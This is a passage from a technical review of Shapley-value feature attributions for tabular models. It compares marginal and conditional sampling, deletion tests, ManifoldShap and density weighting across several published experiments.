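Borgonovo and colleagues reran the experiment and calculated the correct importance scores. With marginal sampling, x1 should score 0.167 at any correlation. With conditional sampling, it should score 0.167 when the features are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. When the researchers shuffled x1 freely, its score stayed close to 0.167 for the linear regression and the neural network but rose above that for the random forest.

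They treat 0.033 as the truth, which makes all three models look wrong. But the difference between 0.167 and 0.033 comes from asking a different question, and it would remain for a perfect model. Only the amount by which the forest exceeds 0.167 reflects the trained model, and this forest was also less accurate overall, explaining 85% of the variance in new data compared with 99% for the other two models. The network's good result conflicts with Hooker and Mentch's, perhaps because the two groups trained their networks with different software. How badly a network extrapolates probably has to be checked case by case.

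The two effects are harder to separate on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it and ran the same forest, but unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Extrapolation error may explain some of that gap, but some of it must come from the new forest using other columns in place of temperature, which is closer to the conditional question.

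### Guardrails for a deletion test

Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, looked for signs of the same problem in deletion tests. The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, tracked the model's performance instead of its output. They used neural networks, one artificial dataset and four public ones, covering census income, German credit, phone-sensor recordings of human activity, and spam. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients between a reference row and the explained row, and from two versions of SHAP. With several reference distributions for the attributions, and each test run on both individual and averaged scores, they count 1,350 experiments. (That count assumes five reference distributions, although the paper's abstract and table give four.)

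They compared three replacements for a removed value: the column's median, a draw from the column's own values (marginal sampling), and the value furthest from the original ("max distance"), which was meant as an extreme case.

A steep fall in performance normally counts in an attribution's favour. With max distance on the artificial data, performance collapsed within the first 15% of features, much faster than the known weights of the features could justify. The researchers added three checks to tell such a collapse from a real loss of information:

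- They train a second model on shuffled labels. Its performance shows what a model can achieve without any information, so a curve that drops below this level suggests that the replacement rows are misleading the model.
- They add four columns of random numbers before training. Once the removal order reaches the best-ranked random column, the remaining features probably don't matter and neither does the rest of the curve.
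- They remove features in random order. A useful attribution should make performance fall faster than this.

The paper uses the first two checks to define the infeasible area, which is the area between the shuffled-label level and any part of the curve below it, counted only up to the best-ranked random column. For attributions of individual predictions, this area averaged 0.024 with max distance, about three times the averages with the median (0.007) and marginal draws (0.008). With averaged scores, the three values were 0.012, 0.003 and 0.004, respectively.

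These numbers show that max distance is a bad choice. They are weaker evidence on whether marginal draws are a good choice, because the check only detects performance below the no-information level. The lender's faulty model would pass the check because its outputs outside the band still contain half of the right answer. It would keep beating a model trained on shuffled labels while the deletion test lost most of its ability to distinguish the two rankings. Hameed and colleagues also didn't test a conditional sampler, so their results can't show how much a replacement that fits the kept features would have improved the curves.

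They remove one source of impossible rows by treating each categorical feature as a unit. They add up the attributions of its one-hot columns, give the feature a single rank and replace its value with another valid category. The median replacement uses the most common category, and max distance uses a random different one. Grouping matters because one-hot coding turned the 14 columns of the census data into 100, most of them with tiny scores. After the grouping, the random columns came later in the ranking, which left more of the curve to interpret. Grouping may also explain why max distance did less damage on the census data, where more than half of the columns are categorical.

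### Discarding implausible rows

A tester can also keep marginal sampling and ignore the rows that look implausible. This reduces extrapolation error and is also meant to protect against deliberate manipulation, which is possible when attributions rely on off-manifold rows. Sarpong and Commey include this failure in their survey.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a method called ManifoldShap. The tester chooses a region Z of plausible rows and averages only over the draws that land in it:

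v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) is in Z].

This formula applies when marginal sampling is the right way to represent an intervention on the model's inputs. Computing it involves making the resampled rows as before, discarding those outside Z, and averaging the model's output over the rest. A classifier that separates real rows from artificial ones can identify which to discard.

With the band as Z, the lender's two models give the following results for the applicant at (1, 1). The last column is the margin by which the right ranking wins the deletion test.

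| Sampling | Model | Income | Savings | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | f = x1 everywhere | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Marginal | f = x1 only inside the band | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Marginal, band rows only | either | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Conditional | either | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The faulty outputs no longer matter, and both models get the same scores. Taufiq and colleagues prove more generally that if two models differ by at most δ on every row in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, because no other rows enter the average. A Shapley value averages differences between two such values, so it can differ by at most 2δ between the models. Ordinary marginal and conditional sampling offer no such limit. They also prove that, among the sampling distributions with this protection, none is closer to the marginal distribution in total variation distance.

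The drawback is that savings gets 0.28, although neither model uses it inside the band. With savings kept at 1, the band excludes any income below −0.34, so the kept value carries information about the removed one, as it does in conditional sampling. An unused feature is sure to get zero only if Z is a box, with separate limits for each column, and a box can't match the shape of correlated data. As the correlation rises, the band narrows and the difference from conditional sampling shrinks. At ρ = 0.99, savings gets 0.47, compared with 0.495 under conditional sampling. Taufiq and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiment at that correlation and describe it as a potential failure mode.

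The result also depends on the probability density a row must exceed to be included in Z. The paper recommends choosing the share of real data to keep, such as 99.9%, and setting the threshold at the matching quantile of the estimated densities of held-out rows. No single threshold suits all datasets, because densities vary too much with the number and spread of the columns. A larger Z brings the scores closer to marginal Shapley values but includes more doubtful rows. In one experiment, the scores became inaccurate when Z held only 80% of the data.

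The density is difficult to estimate when there are many features. For the kernel method that the paper suggests, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of rows and d the number of features. Halving the error takes about five times as much data with 5 features and more than 11,000 times as much with 50. For larger tables, the paper suggests a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data and gives a lower bound on the density.

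The method also has no defined value for an applicant whose own row lies outside Z, which is one applicant in a hundred if Z is a 99% region. A tester who draws rows and then discards those outside Z wastes about three in four draws when the correlation is 0.99.

Taufiq and colleagues tested the methods on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that used only the first. They counted how often each method gave the unused feature the larger score. This happened for none of the rows with marginal sampling, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional sampling. They then changed the function outside the region that held 99.9% of the data. The share rose to more than 50% with marginal sampling and about 10% with ManifoldShap.

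Another test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, with two added columns that were correlated with race. The classifier relied only on race for plausible rows but behaved differently on implausible ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked either added column first. Marginal and conditional sampling both ranked one of the added columns first more often than race.

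These comparisons treat the marginal Shapley values of the original function as the correct answer, so they penalize conditional sampling for estimating a different quantity. They compare ManifoldShap with marginal sampling more fairly, because both are meant to estimate the same quantity. The experiments also use hand-written functions, so they don't show how much extrapolation error ManifoldShap removes for an ordinary trained model.

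### Weighting rows by their density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, had earlier proposed a version without a sharp edge. It fills the gaps with fixed reference values x′ and multiplies the model's output by the density p of the resulting row:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest).

An implausible row has a density near zero, so the model's output there hardly counts. A variant averages over many reference rows.

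Yeh and colleagues prove that only this formula satisfies their full list of axioms. Several are versions of Shapley's conditions that apply to the model and the density together. For example, a feature must have no effect on v if neither the model nor the density depends on it. The robustness axiom requires that if |f1 − f2| × p is at most ε for every row, the two models' values of v(S) differ by at most a constant times ε. Two models can meet this condition with a small ε even if they differ a lot where data are rare, as long as they differ only slightly where data are common.

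Conditional sampling fails the robustness axiom, although Frye and colleagues argued in 2020 that it was safe from changes off the manifold. If the kept values are rare, every row that shares them has a low density, so the conditional average consists entirely of outputs from a sparse region. For example, an applicant with a very unusual income has few real counterparts under any kind of sampling.

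In an experiment on census income data, Yeh and colleagues explained pairs of neural networks that made the same prediction for more than 99% of test rows but differed on implausible rows. The score for the "sex" column fell sharply from one network to the other with fixed or marginal replacements, and by more than half with conditional ones. It fell only slightly with density weighting. Density weighting was also fairly fast. It needs the density of particular rows, which the researchers estimated by training a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones. This took 74 seconds for a set of photographs, compared with 2,976 seconds for training a surrogate model to estimate the conditional averages.

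But the scores now explain the model's output multiplied by the density, rather than the output itself, so a feature can get credit just for making the row more typical. With the lender's model f = x1, the applicant at (1, 1) and average values as the reference, savings gets 44% of the total although the model never uses it. If the lender predicts the chance of repayment instead of the chance of default, ordinary Shapley values only change sign, but density-weighted ones also change in size because the density doesn't cancel.

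Taufiq and colleagues found a case where density weighting reverses the ranking of two features. Their example uses independent standard normal features and the function f = exp(x1²/2), which depends only on x1. Multiplying f by the density cancels x1, so the product depends only on x2. The averaged variant of density weighting ranked x2 first for every row they tested, while ManifoldShap correctly ranked x1 first for more than 98%. The features are independent, so correlation did not cause this failure, and marginal sampling would have produced no implausible rows.

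Density weighting also depends on the density's actual value, while ManifoldShap depends only on whether that value exceeds the threshold. In a test with 50 correlated features, the function used only one of them on plausible rows. ManifoldShap identified that feature for about 80% of the rows, whether the density estimate was poor or exact. The density-weighted scores identified it for 10% to 18% of the rows, and using the exact density didn't help.

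The change of target also appears in deletion tests. In one that Yeh and colleagues ran on photographs, density-weighted scores did best when the curve tracked the model's output times density, with an area of 0.207 against 0.270 for ordinary fixed-reference Shapley values (lower is better). When the curve tracked the output alone, the ordinary values did better, with an area of 0.504 against 0.549.

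## Arguments over whether to follow the model or the data

ManifoldShap and density weighting both start from replacements that ignore the kept features, then try to limit the harm from implausible rows. Other researchers disagree about whether replacements should ignore those features. SHAP's definition uses conditional averages, but its software approximates them with marginal ones. Some researchers concluded that the approximation needed improving, while others thought the definition was wrong.

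### Setting an input and observing it

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the approximation. The argument relies on the distinction in Judea Pearl's theory of causality between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value.

Suppose a hidden cause influences three variables, X1, X2 and X3, and all three influence an outcome Y. Someone who observes a high X1 can infer that X2 and X3 are probably high too. The average of Y among cases with a high X1 therefore includes effects of X2 and X3. If someone instead sets X1 by hand, X2 and X3 keep their usual distribution:

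E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = ∫ E[Y | x1, x2, x3] p(x2, x3) dx2 dx3

The "do" marks a value that someone has set. The distribution p(x2, x3) doesn't depend on x1, but it preserves the dependence between X2 and X3. The argument therefore supports drawing X2 and X3 from their joint marginal distribution rather than from the product of their marginals.

The next step applies this to the model instead of the world. Janzing and colleagues separate an applicant's true features from the numbers someone enters into the model. The two are normally equal, but we can imagine entering something else. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations between real incomes and real savings. Setting the inputs in S to the applicant's values therefore gives

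E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal value function. Nobody needs a causal diagram of borrowers' lives to compute it. The intervention acts on the kept features: it takes a random past applicant's row and overwrites the columns in S with this applicant's values.

Their example is the earlier income and savings model with two binary features that are always equal, so conditional Shapley values give half of the credit to the feature the model doesn't use.

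Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using normally distributed data and phone-sensor recordings. They took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, and marginal Shapley values came closer to it than conditional ones. But for a linear model, that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so conditional values could have come closer only through sampling error. The experiments measure how much the two quantities differ, but they can't show which one a user should want.

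### The Dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion without causal language. Their Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for feature i whenever

f(x_i, x_rest) = f(x_i′, x_rest)

for every pair of values x_i and x_i′ and every value of the other features. In other words, an unused feature gets nothing.

Shapley's original theorem, which people often cite to justify SHAP, includes a similar condition, but it applies to v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. A feature that never changes v gets an attribution of zero under either kind of sampling. With conditional sampling, a feature that the model doesn't use can still change v, as savings did in the two-feature example, so conditional Shapley values satisfy the condition for v but not for f.

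In one of their examples, a very rare row has x = 5 and y = 5, and all other rows have x = 1 and y = 1 or 2. The model outputs y², which is 25 for the rare row and about 2.5 on average. Either value alone identifies the rare row, so conditional sampling splits the difference of 22.5 equally between x and y, giving 11.25 to x even though the model never uses it.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients using Lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The model kept three of the ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional Shapley values.

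Part of this result comes from estimating the conditional averages by averaging the model's output over patients who exactly matched the explained patient on the kept features. If nobody else shares any of the patient's values, knowing any one feature identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Matching patients within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations reduced the problem, but the two settings gave different scores. A better estimator could fix this instability, but the unused features would still get nonzero scores.

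Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is f = 100x + y, and the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output by 1, but y's conditional Shapley value falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 implies a high output.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace removed features with values from a single reference row. They prove that this method is the only one that satisfies Dummy and four other axioms, plus some technical conditions. Averaging its attributions over reference rows from the data gives marginal Shapley values, which also satisfy Dummy. With a single reference row, the user can choose the comparison. For a refused loan, the reference can have the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation attributes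 nothing to age, which the applicant can't change.

### Models that agree on every real row

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead treat the conditional values as the right target. The phrase "more accurate approximations to Shapley values" in their paper's title, applied to dependent features, presupposes this. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2019 method draws the removed features from a fitted normal distribution, a copula (which models the dependence between columns separately from each column's own distribution) or the observed data. Janzing and colleagues cite this work as an attempt to improve SHAP in the wrong direction.

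Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give a fuller defence of conditional sampling. They start from the fact that related columns leave a model's formula partly arbitrary. Suppose savings always equalled income. The three models below would then make the same prediction for every real applicant, but marginal Shapley values for the applicant at (1, 1) would differ:

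| Model | Marginal: income, savings | Conditional: income, savings |
|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| f = x2 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| f = (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The main disagreement is over whether these models should get different explanations. The Dummy axiom covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, so it treats the models as different. Frye and colleagues regard them as the same model written in three ways. One argument for the first view is that the data may change. If the lender's savings records become corrupted, f = x1 will be unaffected and f = x2 will fail, and only the marginal scores show this in advance.

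One argument against marginal sampling is that a developer could rewrite a model to hide its use of a feature. If the other columns determine an applicant's sex, a developer can replace the sex column in the formula with a function of those columns. The decisions stay the same, but the marginal Shapley value for sex falls to zero.

Frye and colleagues tested a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. With marginal sampling, the average score for sex fell to zero after the further training, but with conditional sampling it was similar for both networks. In a similar test by Yeh and colleagues, the conditional score also fell sharply, so conditional sampling doesn't reliably expose this kind of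 change.

### What the other experiments on the data manifold measure

They also show that if the model's output equals the true probability of each class, the conditional value function v(S) becomes p(y | x_S), the probability of the class given only the features in S. A feature then gets credit for how well it predicts the label.

To check this, Frye and colleagues used a survey of drug consumption with ten binary features and trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. The match supports their interpretation, but it also supports the opposing side's objection that conditional values for an accurate model describe the data and add little information about the particular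 model.

One experiment tested explanations of outlier detection on 10,000 rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector found every outlier. A correct explanation gives those five features the five largest scores, but marginal Shapley values did not do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors.

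Frye and colleagues attribute the problem to uncontrolled model behaviour on implausible rows. That may be part of the cause, but the problem would arise even with a perfect anomaly detector. Marginal sampling often combines features from a row of zeros with features from a row of ones, and such a mixture really is an outlier. Even an ordinary feature can then get credit for making a row unusual. The scores may correctly describe what happens when someone overwrites values in random rows, but they don't explain why the original row stood out.

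They also show that marginal sampling can give a useful feature a negative global score. A global Shapley value averages a feature's scores for each person's true class, and Frye and colleagues interpret it as the feature's share of the model's accuracy. In their example, half of the patients have a severe disease. Treatment is intensive for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and the model predicts these chances of death:

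| Severity | Mild treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 10% |
| Severe | 90% | 80% |

The formula gives treatment a global value of −0.023 with marginal sampling and 0.054 with conditional sampling. A negative share of accuracy makes little sense, because knowing the treatment helps predict who will die. Marginal sampling also produced a large negative value for a neural network that predicted the age of abalone (a kind of sea snail) from seven closely related measurements of size and weight and a few other features. These results are good reasons not to read marginal values as shares of accuracy, but they don't show that marginal values misdescribe the model, whose prediction does fall when treatment is intensive.

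### When the output is a probability

Covert and colleagues give a more formal argument for conditional sampling. If a model's output estimates the probability of an outcome Y, we can read v(S) as the estimate for someone who knows only the features in S. Under the laws of probability, these estimates should be consistent with one another and with the distribution of the features.

They prove that, for any given distribution of the features, the only value function that meets this requirement is the average of the model's output over the removed features, conditional on the kept ones. Their Proposition 6 covers classifiers that estimate the probability of each class, and Proposition 7 covers regression models that estimate the expected value of Y.

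In the earlier table of loan applicants, the average prediction for low-income applicants was 39%, while marginal sampling gave 35%. If the model's predictions are accurate, 39% of low-income applicants default. The 35% is a correct average over the rows the tester made, but it is the wrong probability of default for low-income applicants.

Marginal sampling can produce values of v that no probability distribution could give. Suppose half of the people have two features, the other half have neither, and the model outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With nothing known, v is 0.5. With only the first feature known, marginal sampling gives 0.5 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't, which averages to 0.25. If these were real probabilities, the average would still be 0.5, because the average probability after learning a fact must equal the probability before learning it.

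The propositions assume that the model's output estimates a probability or an expected value, though the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. They don't cover arbitrary risk scores or ranking scores. They also don't cover log odds, which many explanations use, because averaging log odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. For example, probabilities of 50% and 99% average to 74.5%, but averaging their log odds and converting back gives 91%.

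The distribution of the features is also an assumption. The product of marginals satisfies the propositions if we assume all features are independent, and a fixed reference row satisfies them if we assume everyone has the reference values. Conditional sampling is special only if we also require the distribution to match the real data.

Someone who accepts all of this can still agree with Janzing and colleagues, because the propositions apply to a model's output interpreted as a belief about Y, while the causal argument applies to the output as the result of running a program.

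### Chen and colleagues' experiments

Chen and colleagues argue in a 2020 paper that the right method depends on whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they illustrate each case with an experiment.

They first showed the difference on NHANES, health survey data from 25,535 people in the United States. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal Shapley value for BMI was zero. When the researchers included BMI in the list of features to explain, conditional Shapley values gave it credit and reduced the scores of the other features. Conditional scores therefore depend on which columns the analyst lists, even if the model stays the same.

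Support for following the model came from the LendingClub test described earlier, which sets features to their means in order of Shapley value. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default far more than using the conditional one.

The design of the test made this result almost certain. The model was a logistic regression, so its log odds were a linear function of the features. Setting feature i to its mean lowers the log odds by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's marginal Shapley value. Ranking by that value puts the largest decreases first, so no other ranking can produce a larger total decrease at any step. Chen and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

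The lender's model f = x1 + 2·x2 illustrates the mismatch. For the applicant at (1, 0.8), the marginal Shapley values are 1 for income and 1.6 for savings, which ranks savings first. The conditional values are 1.54 and 1.06, which ranks income first. The marginal ranking will therefore score better on a test that sets features to their means. The LendingClub result confirms that marginal values predict the effect of this kind of replacement. The result is weak evidence about what real applicants could achieve, because the test assumes that a person can move each feature to the average without changing the others.

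To test the case for following the data, Chen and colleagues used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and created an artificial drug response by adding up the activity of those genes and some noise. They then trained a Lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at each cutoff in the list, and both did better than chance.

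When several genes are correlated, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, so a gene that truly affects the response can end up with a coefficient of zero. Marginal sampling then gives that gene a score of zero, while conditional sampling gives it some credit through its correlation with the genes that Lasso kept. Conditional sampling also gives credit to genes that have no effect but are correlated with the kept genes.

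Chen and colleagues then changed the model instead of the sampling. They used Elastic Net, a relative of Lasso that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Marginal Shapley values for the Elastic Net model recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values for the Lasso model, and performed about as well as conditional values for Lasso. Estimating the quantities needed for conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and training the Elastic Net took seconds. A scientist who wants attributions that follow the data and is free to choose the model therefore doesn't necessarily need conditional sampling. An auditor who has to explain someone else's model can't make this change.

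### How stable the scores are

The two methods also differ in how much the scores can change after a small change to the applicant's row or to the model. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive upper limits for both. They assume that the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between rows and never exceeds B in absolute size. For conditional sampling, they also need a constant M that limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes as the kept values change. With d features, the limits for Shapley values are:

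| Change | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Row moves from x to x′ | 2√d × L × distance | 2√d × (L + 2BM) × distance |
| Model changes from f to f′ | 2√d × largest difference on any row | 2√d × largest difference on rows that can occur in the data |

The limits favour marginal sampling when the row changes and conditional sampling when the model changes. Under conditional sampling, a small change in income also changes which loan amounts the tester draws, and this adds the term 2BM. For normally distributed features,

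M = ½√(λ_max − λ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse covariance matrix. With two standardized features, M is 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99. For a model with L = 1 and B = 1, the factor L + 2BM is then about 4 and 11, compared with 1 for marginal sampling.

Actual scores may be much more stable than these limits require. Lin and colleagues describe the limits as conservative, and the lender's model f = x1 supports that. At a correlation of 0.9, when the row changes, the model's conditional Shapley values move at most 1.11 times the distance the row moves, and its marginal values move at most that distance.

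When the model changes, the effect on v(S) depends on how many of the tester's rows land where the old and new models disagree. If two models agree on a region and a share q of the rows falls outside it, their values of v(S) can differ by up to 2Bq. For the applicant at (1, 1), redrawing income puts 38% of the rows outside the band that contains nearly all real applicants, so two models that agree inside the band could have values of v(S) that differ by up to 0.76B.

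Conditional sampling offers this protection only when some rows are impossible, such as those where the parts of a debt don't add up to the total. Its limit uses the largest difference on any row that can occur, however rarely. A normal distribution gives every combination some probability, so the two limits for a change of model are equal when the features are normally distributed.

Stability is also a poor measure of quality on its own. A method that gives every feature a score of zero is perfectly stable.

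### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work treats marginal versus conditional sampling as a choice that researchers should report. Sarpong and Commey write that there is no "assumption-free" attribution method, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The developers of shapr continue to improve estimates of conditional values, as do Olsen and Christensen in their 2026 work on tabular foundation models.

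Other authors choose according to their purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as showing how a model relies on its features. It defines the marginal and conditional variants and notes that one of the properties it presents holds only for the marginal variant.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, consider an auditor who has a table of applicants and predictions but can't run the model on new rows. Many models with different Shapley values could have produced the same predictions, so the auditor can't recover the actual model's values. Fonseca and Stoyanovich call attributions that are true to the data "the only coherent target" in this situation. Their tool is a neural network trained on artificial datasets for which they had computed Shapley values. It estimates the average attribution over the models that could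 plausibly have produced the predictions. This differs from conditional sampling, even though they describe it with Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the data".

A third group considers both kinds of sampling incomplete without causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objected that many explanations ignore how changing one feature can change another in the real world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) takes a similar position in its full title, which states that measuring feature importance "needs causal context".

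### Choosing a question for each use

A developer who is debugging a model and wants to know whether a column affects the output should use marginal sampling. Apart from sampling error, a nonzero score for an account number or a leaked label means that the model uses it. Conditional sampling could give the same score to a harmless column that is correlated with a useful one. However, the developer should check whether the marginal score depends on implausible rows, because a model that looks wrong on those rows may work well for every real customer.

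Neither marginal nor conditional sampling is enough to work out what a refused applicant should change, a problem known as recourse. Marginal scores are useful when the applicant can change one entry without affecting the rest, such as by correcting an error in the file. But suppose the model uses only savings, and raising income by one unit would raise savings by 0.9. Income then has a marginal Shapley value of zero, although a higher income would improve the applicant's score. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes a version that measures a feature's total effect and separates it into direct and indirect parts, but this version requires assumptions about which features cause which.

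**Bias audits.** An auditor can use marginal sampling to test whether a model uses the sex column, though a developer can hide the dependence, as the census experiment showed. Conditional sampling is better for testing whether the model's decisions carry information about sex, but a high score doesn't prove that the model uses the column. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional sampling could lead an auditor to accuse a lender that had properly excluded the feature. It therefore makes sense to compute both scores. A score near zero with marginal sampling and a large one with conditional sampling suggests that other columns are acting as a proxy for sex. Chen and colleagues point out that an auditor can also look for proxies with simpler methods, such as checking correlations.

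**Scientific discovery.** The leukaemia experiment supports using conditional sampling, or a model that spreads credit, to list candidates for further testing. It doesn't support reading the scores as causal effects. In the disease severity example, the model predicts an 80% chance of death for a severely ill patient who receives intensive treatment, compared with an average of 50%. Conditional sampling gives the treatment a score of +11 percentage points, because intensive treatment is a sign of severe disease. Marginal sampling gives it −5, because the model predicts fewer deaths among intensively treated patients than among others of the same severity. If treated patients die more often only because they are sicker, the marginal score has the right sign, and a researcher who relied on the conditional score would wrongly conclude that the treatment was harmful.

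## How the sampling choice in a test favours some attribution methods

In the LendingClub test, marginal Shapley values scored best because they equalled the changes the test measured. The match was exact because the model was linear, but deletion tests in general have a weaker form of the same problem. A deletion test has to compute its own v(S), and it tends to favour attributions computed from the same v(S).

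### Attributions tested on their own value function

A deletion curve plots v as features are removed in a single order, so with d features it covers d + 1 of the 2^d possible feature sets. Shapley values average the changes in v over all removal orders. If the test and the attribution method replace removed features in the same way, the curve consists of values already used to compute the attribution scores.

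With two features, this decides the result. Removing income first leaves v({savings}) in the middle of the curve, and removing savings first leaves v({income}). Both curves start and end at the same heights, so the ranking with the smaller middle value wins. The gap between the two Shapley values is

φ_income − φ_savings = v({income}) − v({savings}),

so removing the feature with the larger Shapley value first always leaves the smaller middle value. Whatever the model, Shapley values can't lose a two-feature deletion test that uses their own v.

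The lender's model f = x1 + 2·x2 shows the consequence. For the applicant at (1, 0.8), with a correlation of 0.9, marginal Shapley values rank savings first and conditional ones rank income first. The deletion areas are:

| Ranking | Test with marginal draws | Test with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| savings first (marginal Shapley values) | 1.15 | 2.05 |
| income first (conditional Shapley values) | 1.45 | 1.81 |

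A smaller area is better, so each ranking beats the other in the test that uses its own sampling method. The lender can't use either result to choose an attribution, because the tester's choice of sampling method determined which ranking would win.

With more than two features, Shapley values are guaranteed the best score in a test that uses the same v if v is additive, meaning that each feature adds a fixed amount whichever others are present. Interactions between features can remove this guarantee. Suppose a risk score adds 3 points when income and savings are both low and 1 point for a missed payment, and removing a feature cancels its effect. An applicant with all three problems scores 4, and the Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Removing the features in that order gives outputs of 4, 1, 1 and 0. Removing the missed payment second gives 4, 1, 0 and 0, which is better because the output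 reaches 0 sooner. Savings has no effect after income is removed, so removing it second achieves nothing. Using the same v therefore favours Shapley values but does not guarantee them the best score.

### Three tests of the same digit explanations

Covert and colleagues measured this advantage on handwritten digits. They trained a 14-layer network and explained its loss on individual images with 25 methods, combining five ways of removing pixels with five ways of turning the resulting values of v into scores. They then ran deletion and insertion tests on 100 digits under three kinds of removal:

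- setting pixels to zero, which is black in these images
- using a surrogate, a second model trained to predict the network's output from whichever pixels remain
- using a new classifier trained on digits with missing pixels

The curves track the loss, so a higher deletion score is better. The scores for the five kinds of Shapley values were:

| Removal used to compute the Shapley values | Test with zeros | Test with surrogate | Test with new classifier |
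|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Uniform random values | 5.003 | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Product of marginals | 5.611 | 0.888 | 1.060 |
| Joint marginal draws | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

Of the five methods, Shapley values computed with zeros rank first when the test uses zeros and last in the other two tests. Shapley values computed with the surrogate rank last when the test uses zeros and first in the other two. A researcher who ran only one test could therefore have reported either method as the best or the worst, depending on the test.

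Tests that remove pixels by setting them to zero favour Shapley values computed the same way, partly because most of a digit image is already black. Setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, so these Shapley values give it no credit, even where a blank area is informative, such as the gap at the top of a 4 that distinguishes it from a 9. Shapley values computed with the surrogate can give the gap credit, because the surrogate can treat it as unknown. But when the test sets the gap's pixels to zero, the image stays the same, and every such step counts against the attribution.

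The scale of the scores also differs between tests. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of about 2.3. An average loss of 10.3 along the curve means the network was confidently wrong for much of the removal. Some of this error is legitimate, since erasing part of an 8 can produce a 3. The rest is probably extrapolation error on digits with patches blacked out, and it improves the attribution's score in the test with zeros.

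The other three methods keep the same order in every test, with joint marginal draws ahead of the product of marginals and uniform values last. None of the tests used these replacements, so the order can't be explained by a method sharing its replacement with the test. Their order is therefore better evidence than the comparison between zeros and the surrogate.

The match had less effect on insertion scores, where lower is better. In the test with zeros, joint marginal draws scored 0.125, slightly better than zeros at 0.134. In the test with the surrogate, the surrogate's Shapley values scored 0.014, compared with 0.025 for joint marginal draws and 0.100 for zeros.

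The new classifier measures how much information the remaining pixels carry about the digit, regardless of how the original network makes its predictions, so it isn't a neutral test even though none of the attribution methods used it. Suppose the lender trained a new model to predict x1 when some columns might be missing. With income removed, it would predict 0.9 for an applicant whose savings are 1, which is the conditional v(S), although the original model f = x1 never uses savings. Covert and colleagues make the same point about their own result. The surrogate and the new classifier both approximate conditional removal, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that the surrogate's explanations are better.

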